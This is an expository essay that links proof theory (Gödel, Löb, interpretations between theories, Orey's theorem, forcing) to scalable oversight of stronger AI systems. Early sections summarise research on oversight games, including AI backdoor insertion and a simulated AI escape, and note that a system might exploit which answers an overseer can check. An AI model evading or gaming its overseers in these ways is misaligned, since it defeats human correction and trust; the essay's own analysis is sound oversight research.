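# When one reasoner can simulate another's reasoning, and what AI oversight needs from that

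## Reasoners as formal theories, and the question about oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or a smaller AI system, and it has to judge the overseen system's conclusions or actions even though it may be unable to follow the reasoning behind them. One way to make this difficulty precise is to use mathematical logic to model each reasoner as a set of axioms and their consequences. The question is then whether the overseer's own axioms are enough to reconstruct the overseen system's reasoning.

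Suppose an overseer accepts only the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, and a system with far stronger axioms gives it a conclusion about whole numbers and a proof. Something close to this happened in November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, after several independently written checkers had accepted the file. Maier (2026) reported that week, in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole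 argument.

The conclusion, the Riemann hypothesis, can be stated in arithmetic because it is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which puts an explicit upper bound on the sum of the divisors of every whole number above 5040. The axioms behind the proof are much stronger than arithmetic. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino proved that Lean yields exactly the same theorems about numbers and sets of numbers as standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove that even one exists.

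Must the arithmetical overseer redo the 17 million lines in its own terms before it accepts the ceiling on divisor sums? That would be a great deal of work, if it is possible at all. Even the easier task of showing that a given Lean proof does not need inaccessible cardinals seems hard. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat server (Buzzard and Rute, 2025), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said that Mario Carneiro, who analysed Lean's logic, had thought about automating this task. The obstacle was that universes, the layers of types that give Lean its strength, appear everywhere.

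With less work, the overseer can instead run a checker to confirm that the file is a valid proof from Lean's axioms. But this establishes only that Lean's axioms prove the inequality, and the overseer wanted to know whether the inequality is true. Inferring its truth from the proof requires a justification, and most of the logic below concerns what that justification could be.

### Why the gap makes oversight hard

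Definitions of scalable oversight differ in what they treat as scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

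These are different problems. In the 2016 version, a person could judge any one of the system's actions given a few days, but there are a million actions. The difficulty is the total time required, so a model of reasoning that ignores time is of little use here. In the 2022 version, more time may not help, because the overseer lacks something the overseen system has. Ordinary supervision assumes that the supervisor can recognise a good answer. When that assumption fails, training rewards whatever the overseer finds convincing, and a convincing wrong answer gets as much reward as a right one.

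In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the gap weakens oversight. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an adversary, and rated both sides on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how well oversight would work in stages, with each trusted model vetting a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance that every stage succeeds was 51.7% in debate, where two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. It was 13.5% in the hidden-role game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI system. All four figures fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

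The players were older models and the percentages come from fitted curves, so they aren't reliable forecasts for current systems. The differences between the games will probably hold up better. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the guard, while in debate it helped the judge but not the debaters. The harm from a capability gap therefore depends on how the overseer can interact with the stronger system as well as on the size of the gap.

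*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that two common approaches, giving the overseer more computing power and staging debates, might not scale to superhuman systems.

### Theories and what they prove

A formal language specifies which strings of symbols count as sentences. Axioms are sentences a reasoner accepts without argument. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of inference. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof. A theory is a set of axioms together with all its theorems. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ" and T ⊬ φ for "T does not prove φ". The theories that matter here have axioms a computer can list, so a computer can also check their proofs.

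The model identifies a reasoner with a theory. What the reasoner would accept, given unlimited time and no slips, is what the theory proves.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language and carries no information. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences; for claims about whole numbers, "true" means true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory can be sound for one class of sentences but not for others. Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent theory can be unsound, and Gödel's theorem will provide an example.

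Four theories recur in the literature on comparing reasoners:

- Peano arithmetic, or PA, has the basic laws of addition and multiplication and allows proof by induction for every property that its language can express.
- Q, due to Raphael Robinson, keeps a handful of those laws and drops induction, which leaves it too weak to prove that a + b always equals b + a.
- Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, describes sets in general and suffices for most of mathematics, particularly once the axiom of choice turns it into ZFC.
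- Gödel-Bernays set theory, or GB, adds classes, collections that may be too large to be sets, and needs only finitely many axioms where ZF needs infinitely many.

PA is the arithmetical overseer of the opening case. Lean stands well above ZF.

### Three kinds of claim

How much an overseer has to take on trust depends on the logical form of the claim it receives. Logicians classify arithmetical claims by the order in which "some number" and "every number" appear before a test that a computer always finishes.

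| Class | Form | Everyday example | Example from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | Some number passes the check | This program halts | Lean's axioms prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Π1 | Every number passes the check | This program never halts | The Riemann hypothesis, as Robin's inequality |
| Π2 | For every number there is another such that the pair passes the check | This program halts on every input | Beyond every number lie two primes that differ by 2 |

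If a Σ1 claim is true, running the corresponding program until it halts will confirm it. Even Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, because it can carry out the finite calculation. One counterexample refutes a Π1 claim, but no finite run confirms it, because a program that has run for a year without halting may still halt later. Finite observation can neither confirm nor refute a Π2 claim, such as that a program halts on every input, because success on a billion inputs leaves the rest untested, and a run that hasn't stopped may just be slow.

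The Π2 entry in the table is the twin prime conjecture. Bresolin and Mamino use it in a thought experiment much like the opening case, where someone hands a mathematician a Lean proof of the conjecture and the mathematician has to decide whether to believe it. Their mathematician already accepts infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, and they conclude that this mathematician should believe the result. An overseer confined to PA cannot use that argument.

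### Two limits on self-knowledge

A computer can number the sentences and proofs of a theory T, so statements about them can be expressed in arithmetic. Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is the arithmetical Σ1 sentence stating that some number encodes a proof of φ in T. Con(T) is the Π1 sentence stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and it is the usual way to express the consistency of T in arithmetic.

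Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency sentence. In symbols, for any theory T with listable axioms that includes induction for Σ1 properties:

**If T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T).**

Löb's theorem concerns a reasoner's trust in its own proofs. Suppose T proves, of some sentence φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. One might hope for this to hold of every φ, as a sort of general self-endorsement. Löb showed that it happens only where T proves φ anyway:

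**If T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.**

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* points out that Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's. Suppose a theory T proves Con(T). Then T proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable in T, and therefore that if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives Lean-checked proofs of both theorems.

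This is a problem for the overseer in the opening case. PA can confirm that Lean's axioms prove the Riemann hypothesis, since that is a true Σ1 sentence, but it cannot prove that those axioms are consistent. They include everything PA proves about numbers, so a proof of their consistency would give PA a proof of its own consistency. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's file come with a formal proof that they never accept a false proof, but that guarantee is relative to set theory, so it reassures only an overseer that already accepts set theory.

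Gödel's theorem also gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but unsound: ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, because otherwise ZFC would prove Con(ZFC), which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 has a proof from the axioms of ZFC, when no such proof exists. An overseer that required only consistency would accept this reasoner.

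The second theorem is easy to overstate because it concerns one particular sentence, and other sentences also have some claim to express consistency. In a well-known example that Saitou and Noguchi include, a proof counts only if no smaller number encodes a proof of the opposite conclusion, and T can prove that it is "consistent" in this altered sense. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further by offering a proof, formalizable in PA, that PA is consistent in the sense Hilbert originally had in mind. It rejects the common gloss that no system can establish its own consistency, but does not dispute Gödel's mathematics. An overseer that wants to derive further claims inside its own theory T would usually need the standard sentence Con(T) as a premise, and T still cannot prove that sentence.

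The phrase "includes arithmetic" is too narrow if taken literally. The language of set theory has no symbol for addition, yet Gödel knew that his theorem applied to set theory. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, therefore states the theorem using a broader relation called interpretation. One theory interprets another if some translation between their languages turns every axiom of the second into a theorem of the first. In Visser's version, no consistent theory with listable axioms interprets a certain weak arithmetic together with the theory's own consistency sentence, so a reasoner cannot avoid Gödel's theorem by changing its vocabulary. Pavel Pudlák showed that Q can serve as the weak arithmetic.

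Logicians call this relation interpretability. In AI research, the word has an unrelated meaning: the study of what happens inside a neural network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists interpretability in this second sense among the approaches to scalable oversight because it aims to show what a model does internally, not only what it outputs. The longer name "network interpretability" avoids the confusion. An overseer could have a complete account of a network's circuits but no way to derive its conclusions, or a translation of its axioms but no idea how the hardware works.

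### Whether AI systems are anything like theories

The main objection to this approach is that real AI systems are not formal theories. A theory contains every consequence of its axioms, however long the proof, whereas a language model can accept some premises and miss what follows from them two steps later. A theory with one contradiction proves everything, but a model that contradicts itself does not go on to assert that 0 = 1. AI systems also learn from evidence, hold views with more or less confidence and drop them when the evidence changes, none of which a fixed list of axioms does. The guards in the games of Engels and colleagues relied on judgements that were right some of the time, not on proofs.

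The objection does not apply to a system whose claims an overseer accepts only with a machine-checked proof. The accepted claims are theorems of a definite theory, however the system found them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, established that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Claude may have found the proof by analogy, luck or half-remembered papers, but none of that enters the proof itself. The overseer only has to decide whether to believe what those axioms prove, which is exactly the question that logic treats. In this case, the model fits the system's certified output, though not the network that produced it.

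For everything else the model is an idealisation, and its impossibility results apply more readily than its positive ones. If a reasoner with unlimited time and perfect accuracy cannot derive a conclusion from its axioms, then neither can a slower, more careless one that argues validly from the same axioms. Positive results need more care, because a derivation that exists in principle may be too long for any overseer to write down. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, relies on a comparable idealisation in its alignment research. It looks for proofs that a training process would meet its specification given enough data, time and network capacity, and pairs them with experiments, partly because full formal verification of AI systems may be too hard.

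The objection still holds for learning from evidence. An overseer may rely on a system because its last thousand answers checked out, and neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's rules that out. The theorems limit an overseer that wants to base its trust on proof. It is unclear how much a track record should reassure the overseer, particularly if the system can tell which of its answers the overseer can check.

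## How a translation between theories works, and why it transfers consistency

If an overseer's theory T interprets the overseen system's theory S, the overseer can turn each proof in S into a proof in T. The standard definition of interpretation comes from *Undecidable Theories* (1953), where Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson used it to show that no algorithm can decide what various theories prove.

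Joosten and Visser (2000), in *The Interpretability Logic Of All Reasonable Arithmetical Theories*, restate the definition for languages whose special vocabulary consists only of relation symbols, such as "x lies on y". This loses nothing, because a relation can always replace a function: "z is the sum of x and y" does the work of x + y. A translation τ from the language of S to the language of T then consists of two things:

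- a domain formula δ(x) in the language of T, which picks out the objects that the variables of S will range over;
- for each relation symbol of S, a formula of T with the same number of places to stand in for it.

These choices fix the translation of every other sentence. Write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∀x for "for every x" and ∃x for "there is an x". The rules are:

- τ(¬A) is ¬τ(A), τ(A → B) is τ(A) → τ(B), and "and" and "or" work the same way;
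- τ(∀x A) is ∀x (δ(x) → τ(A));
- τ(∃x A) is ∃x (δ(x) ∧ τ(A)).

So τ preserves a sentence's logical structure, except that it changes "every x" to "every x in the domain" and "some x" to "some x in the domain".

Any choice of formulas gives a translation, including a useless one. As *Completions of Restricted Complexity I, Weak Arithmetical Theories* (2025) puts it, a translation relates languages and an interpretation relates theories. The additional demand is on what T can prove:

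**T interprets S if there is a translation τ such that T proves τ(A) for every axiom A of S, and proves that the domain is not empty.**

Authors differ on how a translation should treat equality. Berarducci (1990), in *The Interpretability Logic of Peano Arithmetic*, translates "=" as "=". Joosten and Visser allow another formula to replace it, as long as T proves that the formula behaves like equality. The looser version is often convenient. For example, Enayat, in *Interpretations and Mathematical Logic*, represents a fraction by a pair of integers and counts (a, b) and (c, d) as equal when ad = bc, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) are the same fraction. There are many more variants, and Danyarova and Myasnikov (2025), in *Theory of Interpretations I. Foundations*, complain that the literature uses them inconsistently. The consistency argument below works for all the variants just mentioned.

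### Elliptic geometry inside Euclidean space

In elliptic plane geometry, any two lines meet, so there are no parallel lines. An overseer who accepts only Euclid's geometry might think this is nonsense. Joosten and Visser use elliptic plane geometry as their main example of an interpretation, with three-dimensional Euclidean geometry as T.

Let O be a point in Euclidean space. The domain formula δ(x) is "x is a line through O or a plane through O". The elliptic word "point" becomes "line through O", the elliptic word "line" becomes "plane through O", and "the point lies on the line" becomes "the line lies in the plane". Equality stays as it is. The axioms of elliptic geometry about points lying on lines then translate as follows.

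| Axiom of S | Its translation | Why T proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Any two distinct points lie on exactly one common line | Any two distinct lines through O lie in exactly one common plane through O | Two lines that cross determine a plane |
| Any two distinct lines share exactly one point | Any two distinct planes through O share exactly one line through O | Two distinct planes with a common point meet in a line, and O is on it |
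| There are at least two lines | There are at least two planes through O | Space has more than one plane through any point |
| Every line has at least three points | Every plane through O contains at least three lines through O | A plane contains infinitely many lines through each of its points |

Written out in full, the part of the second axiom that rules out parallels is

∀x ∀y (x and y are distinct lines → ∃z (z is a point on both x and y)),

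and its translation is

∀x (δ(x) → ∀y (δ(y) → (x and y are distinct planes through O → ∃z (δ(z) ∧ z is a line through O lying in both x and y)))).

Elliptic geometry also has axioms about distance, and the translation turns the distance between two points into the angle between two lines through O. The Euclidean overseer still believes that its own lines have parallels, but it has found objects in its own world that behave as elliptic points and lines should.

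### Arithmetic inside set theory

The interpretation of PA in ZF works the same way, with more to check. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interpretations* uses John von Neumann's scheme, in which each number is the set of all smaller numbers. Zero is the empty set ∅, 1 is {∅}, 2 is {∅, {∅}}, and so on. "x is zero" becomes "x has no members". "y is the successor of x" becomes "the members of y are x and the members of x". "x is less than y" becomes "x is a member of y". "z is the sum of x and y" becomes "some finite table starts at x, moves to the successor y times and ends at z". The domain formula must pick out exactly the sets that stand for numbers. It can do this by describing how membership orders them and requiring every non-empty one to be a successor.

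The axiom that zero is not the successor of anything translates to the statement that adding a set in the domain to its own members never yields the empty set. This is true because the result has at least one member. PA also has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property it can express, but a single argument proves all their translations. Suppose a property holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, yet fails for some number. ZF proves that the numbers up to and including that one that lack the property form a set, and that this set has a least member. The least member isn't 0, so it is the successor of a number that has the property. It must then have the property too, which is a contradiction.

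Short axioms can have long translations. The law x + s(y) = s(x + y), where s means "successor of", contains nested functions, which we must first separate. The law then says that if u is the successor of y, v is the sum of x and u, w is the sum of x and y, and z is the successor of w, then v = z. The two-variable equation becomes a statement in six variables, each with its own domain clause.

Ernst Zermelo had earlier proposed an alternative to von Neumann's scheme, in which the successor of n is the set whose only member is n. In Zermelo's scheme 1 is not a member of 3, as it is in von Neumann's, but arithmetic works equally well. An interpretation therefore gives the overseer something that plays the role of the system's objects, and several candidates may fill that role equally well.

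### Translating a proof line by line

Here is a three-line proof in elliptic geometry, with its translation alongside.

| Line in S | Line in T | What T has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any two distinct lines share a point (axiom) | Any two distinct planes through O share a line through O | A Euclidean proof of this theorem |
| 2. There are two distinct lines (axiom) | There are two distinct planes through O | A Euclidean proof of this theorem |
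| 3. Some point lies on two distinct lines (from 1 and 2) | Some line through O lies in two distinct planes through O | A check that the objects are in the domain |

The third line follows in S by applying line 1 to the two geometric lines that line 2 provides. In T, the translated line 1 applies only to objects in the domain, so the overseer must first note that the two planes belong to it. The translated line 2 already includes this fact. The rest of the inference is the same as in S, because τ left the "if", the "and" and the "not" in place.

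The same recipe works for a proof of any length, but the translated proof is longer for three reasons. Each line grows because formulas replace symbols and quantifiers acquire domain clauses, though by no more than a factor set by the translation alone. Each inference may need a few extra lines about the domain. And each axiom needs a proof of its translation, which the overseer can write once and reuse. Suppose that no symbol turns into more than 50 symbols and that no inference needs more than four extra lines of similar length. A proof of a million symbols then becomes one of roughly 250 million, plus a fixed amount for the axioms, which is inconvenient but manageable for a computer.

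*Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama, 2020) gives the general result for a class of interpretations that includes the ordinary kind. If S has finitely many axioms, an algorithm converts its proofs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. If S has infinitely many axioms, the algorithm also needs a fast way to find a proof of each translated axiom. The argument for induction in ZF provides one, since it has the same form for every property.

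### From a contradiction in S to a contradiction in T

Now suppose that S is inconsistent, so that it proves some sentence A and also ¬A. Translating both proofs gives T a proof of τ(A) and a proof of τ(¬A). But τ(¬A) is just ¬τ(A), so T has proved a sentence and its negation. Turned round:

**If T interprets S and T is consistent, then S is consistent.**

An overseer that reasons in T already relies on the consistency of T, so it can also rely on the consistency of S at no extra risk. The translation doesn't show that T is consistent or that S's theorems are true. Whether a translation preserves truth is a separate question.

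The argument needs very little mathematics. Checking it doesn't require believing in planes or infinite sets, because it concerns strings of symbols and a mechanical rule for rewriting them. A theory that can reason about polynomial-time calculations is therefore strong enough to carry it out. Samuel Buss devised an arithmetic of this kind that is far weaker than PA. Pakhomov and Visser (2021), in *Finitely Axiomatized Theories Lack Self-Comprehension*, record the result for theories with finitely many axioms: if T interprets S, then Buss's arithmetic proves Con(T) → Con(S). Logicians call this a relative consistency proof. Two reasoners who share this arithmetic could both accept the proof, even if they disagree about almost everything else.

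When S has infinitely many axioms, the choice of definition matters. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) warns that definitions of interpretation which agree in a moderately strong theory can differ in very weak ones. For instance, one definition requires T to prove every translated axiom of S, while another requires T to prove every translated theorem. Getting from axioms to theorems means combining the proofs of all the translated axioms that a derivation uses into one long proof, and a very weak arithmetic can't always prove that this long proof exists. The difficulty goes away when the proofs all come from a single explicit recipe that is short enough to carry out in the weak theory.

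### The same thing seen through models

A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms are true. Joosten and Visser describe an interpretation as a uniform way to build a model of S inside any model of T. "Uniform" means that the same formulas define the model of S in every model of T. For example, in any model of Euclidean geometry, the lines and planes through a chosen point form a model of elliptic geometry.

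*Relative normalization* (2023) distinguishes interpreting S in T from proving in T that S has a model. An interpretation usually doesn't provide such a proof. A proof in T that a model exists has to refer to the model's whole domain as a single object, whereas an interpretation can use all the objects of T as its domain without collecting them into one. Every theory interprets itself, by the translation that changes nothing. So if an interpretation always gave T a proof that the interpreted theory has a model, ZF would prove that ZF has a model, and hence that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless ZF is inconsistent.

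### The continuum hypothesis and its negation

The best-known relative consistency proofs concern the continuum hypothesis (CH). Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and CH is the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between the two. There are as many real numbers as sets of whole numbers, so CH amounts to the claim that the number of such sets is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable size.

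Gödel showed in 1938 that if set theory is consistent, it remains consistent when CH is added. He used an interpretation in the sense above, with "x is constructible" as the domain formula and membership unchanged. The constructible sets appear in stages, which continue into the infinite, and each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from the stage before. ZF proves that the constructible sets satisfy every axiom of ZF and the axiom of choice. It also proves that, within this domain, every set of whole numbers appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it. There are ℵ₁ such stages and each adds only countably many sets, so there are at most ℵ₁ sets of whole numbers. CH therefore holds in the domain, so ZF interprets ZFC together with CH.

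Making CH false requires more sets of whole numbers, which discarding sets can't provide. ZF cannot rule out that every set is constructible, in which case Gödel's domain is the whole universe and CH is true there. Paul Cohen's papers of 1963 and 1964, the starting point of *Forcing as a program transformation*, introduced forcing, a way to reason about a larger universe without leaving the original one.

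Suppose we want to add ℵ₂ new sets of whole numbers, where ℵ₂ is the next size after ℵ₁. A condition is a finite table of decisions about them, such as "7 belongs to the first new set, 12 does not belong to the fifth". One condition is stronger than another if it contains all the other's decisions and perhaps more. The translation sends a sentence A to "p forces A", where p is a condition, and the rule for negation is the important one:

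**p forces ¬A if no condition at least as strong as p forces A.**

For any two of the new sets, a condition p is a table that covers only finitely many numbers, so one can pick a number it doesn't cover and extend p by putting that number in one set but not the other. Hence no condition forces the two sets to be equal, and by the negation rule every condition forces them to be different. So every condition forces that there are at least ℵ₂ sets of whole numbers. One can also prove that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ remain different sizes in the larger universe, so CH fails there.

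*Formalizing forcing* (Buchholtz 2011) sets out the two steps that now transfer consistency. First, if the forced theory proves a statement, the original theory proves that the statement is forced. Second, the original theory proves that no condition forces a contradiction, because a condition that forces ¬A cannot also force A. So if ZFC with the negation of CH were inconsistent, ZFC would be inconsistent too. *Forcing in proof theory* (Avigad 2004) argues for using forcing to work with proofs directly, though it is often presented as a way to enlarge models. Used this way, forcing also needs only modest resources, since Pakhomov and Visser's result about Buss's arithmetic covers it as well as ordinary interpretations.

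Forcing differs from an ordinary interpretation in its negation rule. An ordinary translation turns "not A" into "not τ(A)", so in any model of T one or the other holds. In forcing, a condition can leave a sentence open. For example, the empty table forces neither that 7 belongs to the first new set nor that it doesn't, because some stronger conditions decide it one way and some the other. In *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*, Kowalik (2025) says that an ordinary interpretation describes a model, while forcing describes an approximation to one. If there is only one condition, nothing stronger can settle what it leaves open, so the two negation rules coincide and forcing reduces to an ordinary interpretation.

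Sometimes an ordinary interpretation can replace forcing. Enayat notes that ZF interprets set theory without CH in the ordinary sense, using an approach due to Dana Scott and Robert Solovay. Pakhomov and Visser report that forcing can be replaced in this way for a class of theories that includes ZF. Whether this is always possible remains open, even for theories that can handle finite lists of their own objects.

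So ZF interprets both ZFC with CH and ZFC with the negation of CH. No consistent theory contains both, but their translations don't conflict in ZF because they are about different domains, just as the meeting of planes through O doesn't conflict with the existence of parallel lines. If ZF is consistent, it proves neither CH nor its negation, since a proof of either would make adding the other contradictory. An overseer working in ZF could rebuild every proof produced by two AI systems, one that assumes CH and one that denies it, and show that neither would reach a contradiction unless ZF did. It would still have no reason to believe one system rather than the other about the real numbers.

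## When an interpretation exists, and whether a reasoner can know it

Every interpretation so far depended on someone thinking of the right translation, such as reading "point" as "line through O" or keeping only the constructible sets. An overseer that searches for a translation and finds none still can't tell whether one exists. Steven Orey found a test that, for an overseer whose theory includes PA, replaces this search with the question of which consistency statements the overseer can prove. Solomon Feferman published a version of the test in 1960.

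### Finite parts and Orey's theorem

Orey's theorem concerns the finite parts of a theory, meaning finite collections of its axioms. PA proves that each of its own finite parts is consistent. If PA_k is the set of PA's axioms with code numbers below k, then PA proves Con(PA_1), Con(PA_2), Con(PA_3) and so on, each by a separate proof. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA cannot prove the single sentence "for every k, PA_k is consistent". Any contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so that sentence is equivalent to Con(PA).

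Berarducci outlines how the separate proofs go. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for any fixed level of complexity some formula defines truth up to that level. But a proof from PA_k might use sentences of any complexity to reach a simple conclusion. Gerhard Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem, which PA can prove, turns any proof into a cut-free one. A cut-free proof uses no lemmas, so every formula in it is part of the statement it proves. A contradiction in PA_k would therefore give a proof of "if these axioms hold, then 0 = 1" in which every formula is below a fixed complexity. PA can define truth up to that complexity and show by induction that every line of such a proof is true. Since PA also proves the axioms in PA_k, it would follow that 0 = 1, which PA refutes.

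Orey's theorem, with its converse, is:

**Suppose T includes PA and S has listable axioms. If T proves Con(S′) for every finite part S′ of S, then T interprets S. If T is also written in the language of PA, the converse holds.**

Berarducci extends both halves to theories in other languages, such as ZF, provided the theory can code finite sequences of its own objects and has full induction. Full induction means that whenever some number has a property that the theory's language can express, the theory proves that a least number has it.

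### From a consistency proof to a translation

The main step in the proof is the arithmetised completeness theorem:

**If T includes PA and proves Con(S), then T interprets S.**

Gödel's original completeness theorem states that every consistent theory has a model. Leon Henkin later found a proof that builds the model out of the theory's own language, in three steps:

1. Add infinitely many new names to the language of S, and list all its sentences.
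2. Go through the list in order. Accept a sentence if it is consistent with S and with everything accepted so far. Otherwise accept its negation.
3. After accepting a sentence of the form "some x has property P", also accept "c has property P" for a name c that has not appeared before.

The accepted sentences include every theorem of S, settle every question in the language, and supply a named example for every existence claim. They therefore describe a model whose objects are the names, with duplicates removed. Names a and b stand in a relation R if the sentence R(a, b) is accepted.

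Arithmetic can describe this process. Names and sentences have code numbers, and "consistent with" is a statement about which numbers code proofs. "The sentence with code n is accepted" is therefore a formula of arithmetic, though no program could decide it in general. The translation takes the codes of the names as its domain and turns R(x, y) into "the sentence that applies R to the names x and y is accepted". T proves from Con(S) that the process starts without a contradiction, and by induction that no later step creates one. T then proves the translation of each axiom of S.

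Unlike in the elliptic example, the overseer here builds a model of the axioms from the other reasoner's vocabulary, and learns nothing about why anyone would believe those axioms.

An overseer that meets Orey's condition may still be unable to prove Con(S), because it proves the consistency of each finite part separately. Feferman's device avoids this problem by describing the axioms of S differently. Let S* contain an axiom of S only if that axiom and all those before it in the list are consistent together. PA can easily prove Con(S*). A contradiction in S* would use finitely many axioms, one of which comes last in the list. But S* contains that last axiom only if it is consistent with all the axioms before it, including the others used, so these axioms cannot lead to a contradiction.

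By assumption, T proves the consistency of each finite part of S. So for each axiom of S, T proves that S* contains it. Applying the completeness construction to S* then gives a translation under which T proves every axiom of S, so the translation interprets S in T.

If S is consistent, S and S* have the same axioms, but T may be unable to prove that they do. For example, PA proves that 0 = 1 can't be derived from the axioms selected in Feferman's way, although these are in fact the axioms of PA (Joosten, Mikec and Visser 2024, *Feferman Interpretability*). This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because PA can't prove that the two sets of axioms are the same.

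The converse is easier to prove. Suppose T interprets S, and let S′ be a finite part of S. The proofs of the translated axioms of S′ use only finitely many axioms of T, so some finite part T′ of T interprets S′. A finite proof witnesses this, so it is a Σ1 fact and PA proves it. PA therefore also proves that if T′ is consistent then so is S′. T proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, including T′, so it also proves Con(S′).

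Berarducci uses Orey's theorem and its converse to show that PA and ZF each need infinitely many axioms. Every theory interprets itself, so if a theory covered by both results had only finitely many axioms, it would be one of its own finite parts and would have to prove its own consistency.

### The least an overseer in PA must add

If PA does not interpret a theory A, the overseer can adopt a further arithmetical assumption that makes an interpretation possible. Con(A) is enough, by the completeness construction. For theories with finitely many axioms, Harvey Friedman showed that nothing weaker will do:

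**If A has finitely many axioms and PA + B interprets A, then PA + B proves Con(A).**

*Friedman-Reflexivity Interpreters as Consistoids* (Visser, 2021) gives a short proof along the lines of Orey's converse. If PA + B interprets A, then so does D + B for some finite part D of PA. PA can verify this, so it proves that if D + B is consistent then A is. PA + B proves that D + B is consistent, and so proves Con(A). To rebuild the reasoning of a system based on GB, for example, an overseer in PA needs to accept Con(GB) and nothing more.

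An overseer that reasons in Buss's weak arithmetic has no such minimum. Visser shows that if this arithmetic does not already interpret a consistent theory A, there is no weakest sentence that can be added to make it do so. Adding Con(A) is still enough, but so is adding the weaker claim that no number in some initial segment codes a proof of a contradiction in A. The segment can always be shortened to give an even weaker claim that is also enough.

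### The Π1 test

When both theories extend PA in the language of arithmetic, Orey's condition has an equivalent form that does not mention consistency. Visser (2021), in *Arithmetical Interpretations*, states it for PA with one added sentence on each side, and the same argument gives the general version:

**If T and S both extend PA in its own language, then T interprets S exactly when T proves every Π1 theorem of S.**

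Suppose first that T interprets S, and that S proves a Π1 sentence π, such as "this program never halts". Some finite part F of S that includes Q proves π, and by Orey's converse T proves Con(F). T also proves that if the program halted, F would prove that it halts, because F can carry out the computation. F would then be inconsistent, which contradicts Con(F), so T proves π.

Conversely, suppose T proves every Π1 theorem of S. S extends PA and proves the consistency of each of its own finite parts. These consistency statements are Π1 sentences, so T proves them too, and therefore T interprets S by Orey's theorem.

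The first half of the argument does not depend on the language of S, as long as S contains Q, so it also applies to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If PA could interpret the theory behind that proof, PA could prove Robin's inequality on its own. An arithmetical overseer that can simulate a system in this sense could itself prove any Π1 theorem the system proves, though it may get the theorem much sooner from the system.

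### Friedman's test for theories with finitely many axioms

Orey's test does not work for a theory such as GB, which has finitely many axioms. GB interprets itself but cannot prove its own consistency, so the converse fails. Friedman found a different test for theories of this kind, provided that they are sequential, which means that they can code finite sequences of any of their objects. The requirement is modest. By a result that *Self-Interpretations and Krajíček-Theories* (2026) recalls, a theory is sequential exactly when it interprets a tiny set theory without discarding any objects or changing the meaning of "equals". Friedman's test, as Berarducci states it, is:

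**If T and S are sequential and have finitely many axioms, then T interprets S exactly when a certain weak arithmetic proves that the cut-free consistency of T implies the cut-free consistency of S.**

The weak arithmetic allows induction only for properties whose quantifiers have explicit upper bounds, and has an axiom that 2ⁿ exists for every n. A theory is cut-free consistent if no cut-free proof, meaning one without lemmas, leads to a contradiction. PA proves that this is equivalent to ordinary consistency, since it proves Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem. But the weak arithmetic can't rule out that a theory has a proof of a contradiction and no cut-free one. Removing the lemmas from a proof can lengthen it beyond any fixed tower of exponentials, and the weak arithmetic can't prove that numbers of that size exist.

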